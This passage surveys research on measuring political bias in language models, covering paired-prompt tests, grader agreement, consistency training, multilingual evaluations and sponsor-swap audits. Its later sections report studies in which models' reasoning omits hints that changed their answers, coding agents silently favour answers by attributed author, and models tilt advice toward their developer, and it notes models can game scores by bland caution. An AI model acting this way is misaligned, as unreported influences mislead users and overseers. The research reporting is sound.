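Anthropic has continued to run the test on newer models. In its 2026 system card for Claude Sonnet 5, which reports the model's safety tests, Sonnet 5, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.8 were within about one percentage point of each other on even-handedness. All three did better with extended thinking, in which the model reasons before it answers, although Anthropic had found no significant improvement from it in 2025. Sonnet 5 refused least often, at 4.7%, and offered opposing perspectives nearly twice as often as Sonnet 4.6. The 4.7% isn't strictly comparable with the 3% reported for Sonnet 4.5 the year before, because Anthropic had changed how its software handles unusual output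 formats, which slightly altered older models' scores. Anthropic's September *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 still has a separate section on political even-handedness.

### Where the graders disagreed

Anthropic used Claude Sonnet 4.5 to grade its own model's responses. Because this could raise doubts about the grades, it had other models regrade the responses to 250 prompts. On even-handedness, Sonnet 4.5 agreed with Claude Opus 4.1 on 94% of pairs and with GPT-5 on 92%. Human graders in a similar exercise agreed with each other on only 85%.

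These percentages look better than they are, because most pairs pass. Cohen's kappa corrects for agreement by chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

Two graders who each passed a random 90% of pairs would agree on 0.9² + 0.1² = 82% of them. With 92% observed agreement, kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance, would be 0.10/0.18, or about 0.56. Anthropic reports a kappa of 0.55 for Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5, and 0.76 for the two Claude models. The graders therefore agree well beyond chance, but the 92% figure makes their agreement look much stronger than it is.

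The two graders, Claude and GPT-5, disagreed most about Llama 4. According to the appendix to Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude*, GPT-5 sometimes passed a pair in which one response sounded neutral but avoided the request, such as by saying only that the issue is complex. It also passed some pairs in which both responses were helpful but one had deeper arguments and better evidence. Claude failed such pairs. Claude's reading seems closer to the stated aim of equal help, since a user who asks for an essay and gets a remark about complexity has not been helped equally. Because of the disagreement, Llama 4's 66%, the most striking number in the comparison, also depends most on the choice of grader.

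### OpenAI's scores for single responses

A month earlier, OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) took a different approach. The company wrote about 500 questions, five for each of 100 topics. The five range from an emotionally charged liberal question through a neutral one to an emotionally charged conservative one. GPT-5 Thinking then graded each response on its own, from 0 (objective) to 1 (very biased), for five faults:

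- dismissing the user's viewpoint
- amplifying the user's slant
- presenting political opinions as the model's own
- covering one side when several deserve coverage
- refusing without a good reason

The grader compares each response with a standard of objectivity, so the two sides' responses don't have to match. This avoids part of the problem with paired requests, but it makes the results depend much more on the standard, which comes from OpenAI's own rules for its models. Even the reference answers that OpenAI wrote to illustrate objectivity did not score zero for bias.

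Grading each response separately can also miss an inconsistency that only a comparison would reveal. If a model adds two caveats to every conservative argument and none to any liberal one, a grader could find each response acceptable. Phan and colleagues argue for judging responses in pairs because many slanted techniques are defensible when judged individually.

OpenAI found little bias on neutral and mildly slanted questions and a moderate amount on charged ones. The highest bias scores for its older models were 0.138 for o3 and 0.107 for GPT-4o, and the GPT-5 models scored about 30% lower than their predecessors. Charged liberal questions made responses less objective than charged conservative ones did. That comparison is hard to interpret because the paired questions differ in content and tone as well as in the asker's apparent politics. On immigration, the charged liberal question is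 an objection to "racist border militarization", while its conservative counterpart is about why the military isn't securing the border.

OpenAI also estimates that fewer than 0.01% of all ChatGPT responses show signs of political bias. Most conversations have nothing to do with politics, so this is a poor measure of how often political responses are biased. If one response in a hundred were political, 0.01% of all responses would be 1% of the political ones.

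### Polarized Contrastive Pairs

Phan and colleagues built a more demanding paired test. Their dataset, Polarized Contrastive Pairs, matches 50 left-coded subjects with right-coded ones, including Barack Obama with Ronald Reagan, Planned Parenthood with the NRA, and Whole Foods with Cracker Barrel. Five templates, such as "Argue that {entity} is {valence}", combine with the words "good", "bad", "right" and "wrong" to make 1,000 paired requests. Some of the combinations are odd, such as "Argue that Cracker Barrel is wrong", where it isn't clear what a good answer would be.

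GPT-5.5 judged the responses on two measures. For sentiment consistency, it looked for differences in rhetoric between the two responses, using a list of 38 techniques in seven categories. These include loaded words, selective caveats and demanding more proof from one side. It recorded no bias, slight bias or frequent bias. For helpfulness consistency, it rated each response separately as unhelpful, partly helpful or helpful. Both scores are averages expressed as percentages.

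The last column below gives the results when Phan and colleagues ran Anthropic's test on some of the same models.

| Model | Sentiment consistency | Helpfulness consistency | Anthropic's even-handedness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 47.4% | 87.6% | Not reported |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 40.5% | 72.8% | 91% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 39.3% | 64.3% | 90% |
| GPT-5.5 | 38.0% | 76.3% | 90% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 33.2% | 78.8% | 82% |
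| Grok 4.3 | 25.2% | 71.5% | 53% |

GPT-5.5 looks fair on Anthropic's test and badly inconsistent on the other, probably in large part because the other is judged more strictly. Anthropic's grader assesses whether two responses are similarly helpful, while a judge with a list of 38 techniques has many more ways to find a fault. Anthropic warns that fewer models will pass an evaluation that considers more dimensions.

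The sentiment score also has no equivalent of a paraphrase baseline. Two long texts about different subjects will differ in tone and emphasis even when neither is political. Running the same judge on responses about nonpolitical pairs, such as violins and pianos, or on two responses to the same request, would show how much inconsistency it reports when there is no political bias. Without that comparison, 38.0% is useful for ranking models but hard to interpret as an amount of bias.

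### How a model can game either score

A model can raise its sentiment consistency by answering every request cautiously, with a balanced overview and a list of caveats. Its tone will then match across each pair, but its answers won't be helpful. Claude 3 Opus, an older model, came close to this, scoring 48.6% for sentiment and only 24.4% for helpfulness.

A system prompt can shift a newer model's results in the same direction. When Phan and colleagues added Anthropic's public instructions on even-handedness to Claude Opus 4.7's system prompt, the model's sentiment consistency rose from 39.3% to 50.8% and its helpfulness consistency fell from 64.3% to 52.4%. The average of the two hardly changed.

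The opposite strategy is to adopt whatever stance each prompt requests. Phan and colleagues say that this produces high helpfulness and low sentiment consistency, because each response is manipulative in the direction the prompt invited, but that doesn't follow if the model advocates equally well for both sides. On the "Argue that" template, Grok 4.1 Fast scored 99.5% for helpfulness and 71.0% for sentiment, so a model can comply almost every time and still be fairly consistent in its rhetoric. Compliance produces low sentiment consistency only when the model is more enthusiastic about one side, or when the judge penalises one-sided writing in itself.

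Helpfulness consistency also has a misleading name, because it is simply average helpfulness. A model that helps fully with every left-wing request and refuses every right-wing one scores 50%, the same as a model that gives partial help to everyone. Only a high score limits the possible gap. If the average is H and at least 50%, the gap between the two sides can be no larger than

2 × (100% − H).

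GPT-5.5's 76.3% would therefore allow a gap of up to 47 points, while a score of 95% would allow one of at most 10.

Neither score shows which side did better. Phan and colleagues illustrate their argument with a case in which GPT-5.5 declined to write a blanket attack on Islam but wrote a long, sweeping critique of Christianity. A table of how often the left or the right benefited would be stronger evidence than this example.

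To check GPT-5.5's scoring, the researchers rescored the models with Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.7 and DeepSeek V4 Pro. The ranking of models was only partly preserved, although they report that it held. Among the six leading models rescored, Grok 4.3 ranked last for sentiment with GPT-5.5 as the judge and third with Gemini. GPT-5.5's own sentiment score ranged from 26.8% to 41.7% depending on the judge.

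### Training for consistency

Phan and colleagues also used their measures to train Qwen3-14B, a small open-weight model from China. They took about 500 political topics from Wikipedia's list of controversial issues and wrote two kinds of prompt. Some were questions about how good or bad a left-wing or right-wing position is, and for these they rewarded the model for substantive answers. The others were requests to "Tell me about" a topic, and for these they rewarded both balance and substance.

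To define balance, Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote two answers to each of these open-ended prompts, one with a subtle left-wing slant and one with a subtle right-wing slant. During training, Gemini placed each new answer on a scale from 1 (like the left-wing example) to 5 (like the right-wing one). The reward is

r = r_bias × r_help,

where r_bias is 4 at the midpoint, 2 one step to either side and 1 at the ends. The value of r_help is 3 for a helpful answer, 1 for one that sits on the fence and 0 for a broken one.

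| Answer | r_bias | r_help | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced and helpful | 4 | 3 | 12 |
| Slightly slanted and helpful | 2 | 3 | 6 |
| Balanced but fence-sitting | 4 | 1 | 4 |
| Strongly slanted and helpful | 1 | 3 | 3 |
| Balanced but broken | 4 | 0 | 0 |

Because the reward multiplies the two parts, the model can't score much by being blandly neutral. If the reward added them instead, a broken but balanced answer would still get 4 points.

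After training on about 1,000 prompts, Qwen3-14B's sentiment consistency rose from 20.9% to 61.5% and its helpfulness consistency from 51.6% to 95.1%. It scored higher than all the leading models on both measures, and all four judges gave it the highest average.

The test overlapped with the training in two ways. The same list of 38 techniques guided both the judge used in training and the judge that produces the sentiment score, so the model learned to avoid the faults that the test measures. Half of the training prompts also have nearly the same wording as one of the five test templates. Using GPT-5.5 to evaluate a model trained with Gemini keeps the model from scoring well just by learning one judge's quirks, but it does not remove these overlaps.

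The trained model's results on other tests are therefore better evidence. On Anthropic's pairs, whose prompts are worded quite differently, its score rose from 82% to 98%. Another test used forced choices to infer how many people of various political orientations the model values as much as a given number of moderates. These exchange rates differed from equality by an average factor of about 28 before training and about 5 afterwards. The model's choices between policies also moved towards the centre, although it was not trained on them. The model seems to have learned something broader than how to satisfy one judge.

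The definition of balance remains a weak point. If Gemini's right-wing examples are milder than its left-wing ones, the midpoint will be too far left, and the trained model will learn the same error. Phan and colleagues found that Gemini's two answers were clearly different in 97.6% of cases, compared with 44.6% for GPT-5.5's, but this check doesn't measure whether the answers are equally far from the centre. Even an exact midpoint between two slanted accounts may not be accurate.

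Harris, Corra and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation-Conditioned Training*, tested whether a model can learn to be fair from slanted material. They trained a small Llama model on articles that were each written from one of four viewpoints, ranging from strongly progressive to strongly conservative. After ordinary training on these articles, the model scored 49.8% on Anthropic's even-handedness test, compared with 82.0% without that training.

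In their alternative method, each training prompt included a label stating the viewpoint behind the article. At test time they gave the model the label "UNBIASED", which had not appeared in training. The score rose to 64.8%, while a version trained with randomly shuffled labels scored 49.4%, so the improvement depended on the labels matching the articles' viewpoints. The method reversed slightly less than half of the drop in score caused by the slanted articles. Harris and colleagues caution that one Claude model wrote the articles and another graded the results, which may have favoured their method.

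The experiment also checks Anthropic's test, since deliberately slanted training sharply lowered the score. But two of the four viewpoints were progressive and two conservative, so a model can evidently become much less even-handed without any obvious reason to favour one party overall.

### The same requests in 16 languages

Almost all these tests are in English and about American politics. In *Clash of Languages*, Amayuelas, Siatras and colleagues (2026) gave 11 models requests in 16 languages on 14 topics, including gender, immigration and democracy. For each combination of model, language and topic, they collected ten passages in favour of a position, ten against it and ten from neutral requests.

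They then measured where each model's neutral passages fell between its own arguments for the two sides. They converted every passage into a vector, trained a classifier to separate the passages for a position from those against it, and applied that classifier to the neutral ones. Scores run from −1 to +1, so a neutral account of immigration that reads much like the model's own case for it would score close to +1. This is a clever way to measure consistency because nobody outside the model has to define the centre, but if both of a model's arguments were slanted, its scale would be slanted too.

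The language of the prompt accounted for 62% of the systematic variation in the neutral point, and the choice of model for 12%. No language leaned the same way on every topic, so an auditor can't correct for language with a fixed adjustment. But systematic variation was only 12% of the total. The other 88% was variation among passages from the same model, in the same language and on the same topic, mostly because the requests were worded differently. A single neutral answer is therefore a very poor guide to a model's political leaning.

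Translation could instead explain this result. Claude Opus 4.7 translated the phrases from English, and all the models received the same translations, so a slightly loaded word in the Greek version would have affected every model's Greek answers.

The researchers also graded 12,318 pairs of arguments with a method like Anthropic's and found 14.5% of the pairs uneven. On gender, immigration and climate change, only 60–75% of pairs were even-handed, and the imbalance was in the same direction in all 11 models, even in four that almost never refused. The overall share of even-handed pairs ranged from 85.9% to 97.2% across judges from three developers, but the least even-handed topics and the direction of the imbalance were the same for each judge.

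### Whether the two sides are equivalent

The main objection to paired requests is that the paired subjects are not equivalent. Obama and Reagan governed in different decades and left different records, so a model that praised them equally might misdescribe at least one. Other pairs are harder to defend, because a model would be wrong to treat both sides identically. Phan and colleagues match Hasan Piker, a left-wing streamer, with Nick Fuentes, a white nationalist, and empathy with logic, which are not opposites.

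They recognise this danger by including false balance, meaning equal weight for unequal arguments, in their list of techniques. A judge that applied this item properly would excuse a difference whenever the evidence justified it. But the judge would first have to know how strong each side's evidence is, which the two sides often dispute.

One reply is that no single pair has to be fair. If a model treats the left better in pair after pair, across religion, economics and television hosts, the pattern is evidence of bias even though each case has its own excuse. Write gᵢ for the gap in pair i, wᵢ for the part of it that the facts warrant, bᵢ for bias and eᵢ for noise. Averaging over all the pairs gives

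average g = average w + average b + average e.

With enough pairs, the noise averages out. Warranted differences in treatment average out only if the pairs in which the left-leaning request deserves better treatment balance those in which the right-leaning request does.

Suppose a model favours the left in 40 of 50 pairs. If each pair were a coin toss, a split at least that uneven would occur about once in 42,000 tries. Chance is therefore an unlikely explanation, but a researcher who had unintentionally matched strong left-wing subjects with weak right-wing ones could get the same result from an unbiased model. Adding more pairs chosen in the same way would make the wrong conclusion look more certain. The coin-toss calculation also treats the pairs as independent, although comparing Rachel Maddow with Tucker Carlson is nearly the same as comparing MSNBC with Fox News.

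Agreement among models doesn't show whether an imbalance comes from bias. The 11 models in the study by Amayuelas and colleagues may share a bias from similar training data, or their responses may all reflect better evidence on one side of a question. The second explanation is plausible for at least some of the imbalance on climate change, since a request to oppose environmental policies may invite claims that conflict with the science.

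The objection applies less to some differences than to others. The amount of existing research should affect the answer when a user asks for research supporting a position, but weaker evidence is a poor reason to refuse a request for a funny story or the best case for a view, or to write a worse one. Anthropic's nine task types would let these requests be scored separately, and a gap that appeared in the stories as well as in the research summaries would be harder to justify.

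An auditor can also test the choice of pairs. Liberals and conservatives could rate how comparable each pair is before anyone sees a response, and the auditor could analyze only the pairs both groups accept. Matching Reagan with several Democratic presidents in turn would show whether the result depends on the choice of Obama. The assumption that the warranted differences cancel out would then depend less on one researcher's judgment, though neither step would prove it.

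Another solution is to check each response against its own correct answer and then compare the error rates. *Polistemics* does this for parties in the 2025 German and Dutch elections. Three models explained where a party stood on an issue, using a passage based on the party's own statement. A panel of other models then checked whether each explanation was faithful to the passage, free of slant and suitably confident. Descriptions of the AfD and the Greens can therefore differ, as long as they are equally accurate.

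When the passage was clear, scores for every German party were between 94% and 99%. Larger gaps appeared when the evidence was missing, vague or contradictory. With the passage removed, Qwen3.6 Flash scored 28 points lower on Die Linke, a left-wing party, than on the others, because it more often answered from memory when it should have reported only a lack of evidence. Across all parties, 79% of Qwen's answers from memory matched the party's real position. The gap therefore reflects how readily the model answered from memory, not hostility to the left.

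The three models also tended to soften parties' language, and in Germany the far-right AfD was the most affected. When the researchers hid the parties' names but left the passages otherwise unchanged, the AfD's score on this measure improved more than any other party's, so the name had contributed to the difference. The evidence is limited because the judges agreed less about softened language than about other kinds of slant, and the same pattern appeared in the Dutch data only when the models answered in English, where it was half as strong.

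## Whether models report the influence of a name

A sponsor-swap test needs many bills and many runs, while reading a model's explanation takes a minute. If a chatbot's explanation of its assessment of the governor bill cites distrust of Republican sponsors, an auditor has found the influence without a swap. An explanation that discusses only the bill's contents is harder to interpret, because the sponsor may still have affected the assessment. Cohen's students attributed their ratings to the details of the programme, although the party's position had moved those ratings by more than a point.

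### What reasoning models leave out

Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer. To test whether that reasoning is complete, researchers add a hint to a multiple-choice question, such as a remark that the user favours option B. They keep the cases in which the hint changed the answer and check whether the reasoning mentions it. In *Lie to Me* (2026), Young cites a 2025 Anthropic study in which Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25% of such cases and DeepSeek-R1 in 39%. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (2026), a review, describes the same problem in GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0, which predate reasoning models. In tests, both often followed a misleading order of answer options and never mentioned the order.

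Young repeated the hint test on 12 open-weight models with 498 questions. The models' reasoning acknowledged the hint in anywhere from 39.7% of cases (Seed-1.6-Flash) to 89.9% (DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale). For hints about the user's opinion, the average was 53.9%. A keyword search found acknowledgments in about 87.5% of the reasoning but only 28.6% of the final answers, so someone who reads only the answer will miss most of them. Three methods of scoring the same 10,276 cases gave rates up to 12.9 percentage points apart.

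*Value Leakage* points out that newer models often ignore hints altogether, so it tested other influences. In one task, a user weighing a job offer asked for research on how much interesting work matters. When the offer came from Anthropic, 50% of Claude Fable 5's answers cited a paper on how employees can reshape their jobs. When the user would be leaving Anthropic, 15% did. Every citation could be accurate, and a reader who saw only one answer would have no reason to object. In summaries of its reasoning, Fable 5 mentioned a possible conflict of interest 58% of the time in the first case and 5% in the second. Most of the other models did so less than 1% of the time.

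### How many explanations should have mentioned the name

An auditor can estimate how many explanations left an influence out, but only by comparing verdicts with and without it. *Value Leakage* treats a model's runs as a mixture. In some runs the influence decides the answer, and in the rest the model behaves as it would without it. If q₀ is the approval rate in the blind condition and q₁ the rate with a sponsor's name that favours approval, the share of runs that the name decided is

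(q₁ − q₀) / (1 − q₀).

Suppose a model approves the governor bill in 50 of 100 blind runs and in 70 of 100 runs with a Democratic sponsor. The name accounts for about 20 of the 70 approvals. If 12 of the 70 explanations cite the sponsor's party as a reason, then at least about 8 of the approvals that depended on the name came with explanations that left the party out. Without the blind runs, the auditor would know only that 12 explanations mentioned the party.

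Chance can make a model's explanations look less candid than they are. *Biases in the Blind Spot* (Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues, 2026) edited details of applications for jobs, loans and university places and checked whether seven models cited those details when their decisions changed. Claude Sonnet 4 approved loans for applicants from minority religions 3.7 percentage points more often. In one pair of otherwise identical applications, it treated the same debt-to-income ratio as an insurmountable problem for one applicant and as outweighed by good credit for the other. It cited religion in only 12.4% of the decisions that changed.

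However, the model judged each version only once, so some decisions would have flipped even if the religion had stayed the same. The published effect size and p-value imply about 350 flips among 2,500 applications, roughly 220 in favour of the minority religion and 130 against. If the 130 were due to chance, and chance produced as many in the other direction, religion explains only about 90 of the 350. A model that reported every real influence would then cite religion in about a quarter of the flipped decisions. The 12.4% still suggests that Claude often left religion out, but much less often than it would seem if religion had caused every flip.

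An auditor also has to distinguish mentioning a factor from relying on it. Grok 4.1 Fast often mentioned an applicant's probable background and then called it "irrelevant to financial underwriting". Such a dismissal counts as reporting the factor under Arcuschin and colleagues' definition, but it is false if the factor affected the decision, so it is safer to count dismissals separately.

### Explanations that follow a label

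Tapwal, Kumar and Maple (2026), in *Faithful or Fabricated?*, tested verdicts and explanations together. Five small open-weight models compared two summaries of a document, chose the better one or declared a tie, and explained their choice. In most of the tests, one language model had written both summaries as paraphrases of each other. Two people checked 100 pairs; one judged 94 of them ties and the other 92.

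The researchers kept the summaries fixed and changed the labels that said whether a language model or older software had written each one:

| Condition | What the model sees | What the condition isolates |
|---|---|---|
| Blind | No labels | Any preference that comes from the texts or their order |
| Truth | Summary 1 has the language-model label, summary 2 the older-software label | Compared with Blind, the effect of adding these labels |
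| Flip | The same labels, exchanged | Compared with Truth, the effect of which summary has which label |
| Placebo | Credible badges that carry no information | The effect of having any label at all |
| Reveal-After | Flip labels for the first verdict, then the Truth labels | Whether the model revises its verdict when only the labels change |

Truth and Flip together amount to a sponsor-swap test. The main measure, label anchoring, is

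movement towards the favoured summary / all movement away from the Blind results.

Because this is a ratio, a shift of half a point can score as high as a shift of 50 points. The raw counts are more informative. With an ordinary prompt, the models chose summary 1 this often:

| Model | Blind | Truth | Flip | Truth minus Flip |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 54% | 100% | 80% | 20 points |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 47% | 86% | 76% | 10 points |
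| Mistral-7B | 55% | 100% | 100% | 0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 46% | 75% | 75% | 0 |
| Zephyr-7B | 51% | 100% | 100% | 0 |

Adding labels greatly changed the verdicts, but it pushed every model towards summary 1 regardless of which label that summary had. A model that preferred one kind of author would have moved in opposite directions under Truth and Flip. Only Gemma and Llama show some sign of such a preference, though Mistral and Zephyr were at 100% and so could not have shown one. When the two summaries had identical text, the models declared a tie in 98% of comparisons despite the different labels.

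The evidence about explanations is weaker. Tapwal and colleagues looked at cases in which the verdict was the same under Blind and Flip and measured how far the explanation had changed, using

distance = (1 − cosine similarity) / 2.

They report distances of about 0.75 to 0.81 and conclude that the models substantially rewrote their explanations. By this formula, a distance of 0.75 means a similarity of −0.5, which is hardly possible for two explanations of the same verdict on the same texts. The reported figures may instead be the share of explanations that changed noticeably, which they also define. A second measure checks whether an explanation is closer to a description of the label-favoured summary or of the other one. The highest score was about 0.43, for Mistral, which is below the 0.5 expected by chance.

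In the Reveal-After condition, 76–85% of verdicts changed once the model saw the other labels. Some models change their answers whenever someone asks them to reconsider, so this test needs a control that repeats the question with the labels unchanged.

Tapwal and colleagues tried two remedies. They first told the model to consider accuracy, completeness, conciseness and fluency before choosing. This gave little protection, as Gemma declared a tie in 84% of Blind comparisons but only 22% with the Truth labels. The second remedy, Proof-Before-Preference, requires the model to write notes with supporting quotations, leave them unchanged, and score the summaries from the notes alone. Gemma then declared a tie in 94% of Blind comparisons and 93% with the Truth labels. Across the five models, the share of verdicts that changed after the reveal fell to 5–22%.

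Ties were usually the right answer here, but a model that declared a tie every time would also look perfectly consistent. Before adopting this method for bills, an auditor should check that it still detects a real flaw in one of the bills. The study's experimental conditions are more useful to auditors than its percentages, because it covers only summarisation, gives no confidence intervals and uses models with 7 to 9 billion parameters.

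### What models condemn in others

Instead of swapping identities, a researcher could also ask a model whether a sponsor's party should affect its judgment, but the model may not follow the standard it describes. In *Large Language Models Exhibit Human-Like Bayesian Hypocrisy*, Vitali and Banaji (2026) tested whether models' judgments differ from their stated standards. They gave GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, both now old, a vignette experiment that had found such a difference in people.

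The models first estimated which of two airline employees, a man and a woman, was the pilot and which the flight attendant. They then learned that one of them had spoken to air traffic control, and updated their estimates. Bayes' rule gives the correct update:

new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio,

where the likelihood ratio is how much more often pilots than flight attendants speak to air traffic control. After some unrelated questions, the models read about Person X, who had learned that a man and a woman had each performed surgery and said the man was more likely to be a doctor. They rated this statement from 1 to 7 for fairness, justness, accuracy and intelligence. People's median ratings were 3 to 4, GPT-4o's were 2 and Claude's were 1. Since the models had used gender in their own estimates, Vitali and Banaji call the low ratings hypocrisy.

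The models' own beliefs partly justify their low ratings for accuracy. In a separate test about a doctor and a nurse, they put the chance that a nurse performs surgery at 0% in at least 99% of trials. On that assumption, anyone who has performed surgery must be the doctor, regardless of gender, so Person X is wrong. Some inconsistency may remain, because the models' final estimates were sometimes below 100%.

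A political version should use evidence that leaves real doubt. The auditor could ask a model how likely the childcare bill is to lead to a tax rise under each party, then ask it to rate the accuracy of a person who gives the same estimates. If the model answers 70% and 30% but calls the person's identical figures inaccurate, its stated standard does not reliably predict its own judgments.

A rating scale can also fail to reveal bias when a model gives the same rating every time. Claude gave Person X a 1 for fairness and for justness in all 840 runs, so Vitali and Banaji could not calculate their statistical test for those two items. In a sponsor-swap test, a model that gave every bill a 1 would have a signed gap and a flip rate of zero, even if it was much more biased against one sponsor than the other. The auditor would need more close calls or a different kind of response, as with a model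 that rejects nearly every bill. In a related experiment, the models divided a small sum of imaginary money. Claude gave nothing to a Person X who favoured the man and 15 cents to one who called the two equally likely, while GPT-4o gave 14 and 15 cents, respectively.

### Warnings and instructions

Even if models don't reliably report the influence of a name, telling them to ignore it might reduce that influence. Ferrari (2026) tried this on people in *Does Informing Partisans About Partisan Bias Reduce Partisan Bias?*, using an experiment whose plan reviewers had assessed in advance. The 798 participants gave their opinions on eight policies, with or without party cues. Some first read a warning that members of Congress from each party sometimes support policies that many of their own voters would reject on careful thought.

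A cue that Republicans in Congress supported a policy and Democrats opposed it raised Republican voters' support by 30.4 percentage points. The warning reduced that effect by 13.8 points. The same cue lowered Democratic voters' support by 20.2 points, and the warning reduced that effect by 6 points, a reduction that was only marginally significant. The warning had no detectable effect when the parties' positions were reversed.

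Ferrari estimates that the warning reduced the gap between the two cues from about 56 points to 47 among Republicans and from 25 to 20 among Democrats, a drop of only about a fifth. People evidently understood the warning, because they became less confident that an endorsement reveals what a policy contains.

Christian and Mazor (2026) compared instructions with real blinding in *Self-Blinding and Counterfactual Self-Simulation Mitigate Biases and Sycophancy in Large Language Models*. They adapted 65 yes/no decisions from DiscrimEval and measured how far each model's answers were from those it gave when the text omitted race and gender. The table shows the average distance in log-odds.

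| What the prompt adds | Qwen2.5-7B | GPT-4.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Race and gender only | 1.34 | 3.85 |
| "Don't discriminate" | 2.48 | 4.85 |
| "Ignore race and gender" | 2.49 | 4.64 |
| "Answer as if you didn't know" | 5.46 | 9.24 |
| A redacted copy in the same conversation | 3.81 | 7.25 |

Every intervention moved the answers further from the blind ones. Part of this distance probably comes from the instruction itself, which often made the models more likely to say yes to everyone. The blind version contained no instruction, and adding the same one there would isolate this effect. The three plain instructions reduced some differences between groups, but both models still favoured Black people under all of them.

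This suggests that an auditor should rerun the swap with the instruction "ignore the sponsor" in every version, including the blind one, before accepting that instruction as a remedy.

### Taking the name away

Blinding works better when the name never reaches the model. Christian and Mazor gave each model a tool for sending a redacted prompt to a fresh copy of itself. The copy can't respond to details that have been properly removed, but the models used the tool unreliably. Even when told to ignore race and gender, or to answer as if they didn't know them, the models called the tool in at most 35% of cases, and most of Qwen's redacted prompts still contained gendered pronouns. Ordinary software or a person should therefore do the redacting.

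*Value Leakage* found a similar contrast in a grading task. Two coding agents, Claude Code and Codex, chose the best of four answers to each question in a file. One model had written all four, but the file attributed them to different models. Both agents favoured answers attributed to stronger models, and neither mentioned the names to the user in any of its 500 evaluated runs. Telling the agents to load only the columns suitable for a fair assessment removed the bias in Claude Code but not in Codex. The bias disappeared in both when they were told to load only the questions and answers, because they then did not see the names.

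A legislative office could similarly delete the sponsor line before a model assesses a bill. It would also have to remove party names from statements of support and other attached material. The model may still guess the party, as it may in a blind condition.

Removing the sponsor's name is impossible when the question is about the sponsor, such as how a bill compares with a senator's voting record, and it would make a forecast of the bill's passage less accurate. Training a model for consistency, as Phan and colleagues did, could cause the same problems if it taught the model to ignore names in these cases too.

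The office can instead split the task. One session assesses the bill without the sponsor's name, and another uses the name to forecast whether the bill will pass. If the bill leaves its funding open, a third session can estimate the chance of a tax rise under that sponsor. The first session then rates the bill once with a tax rise and once without, and the office weights the two ratings by that estimate. The sponsor's name still affects the result, but only through a stated probability that someone can check against the party's record.
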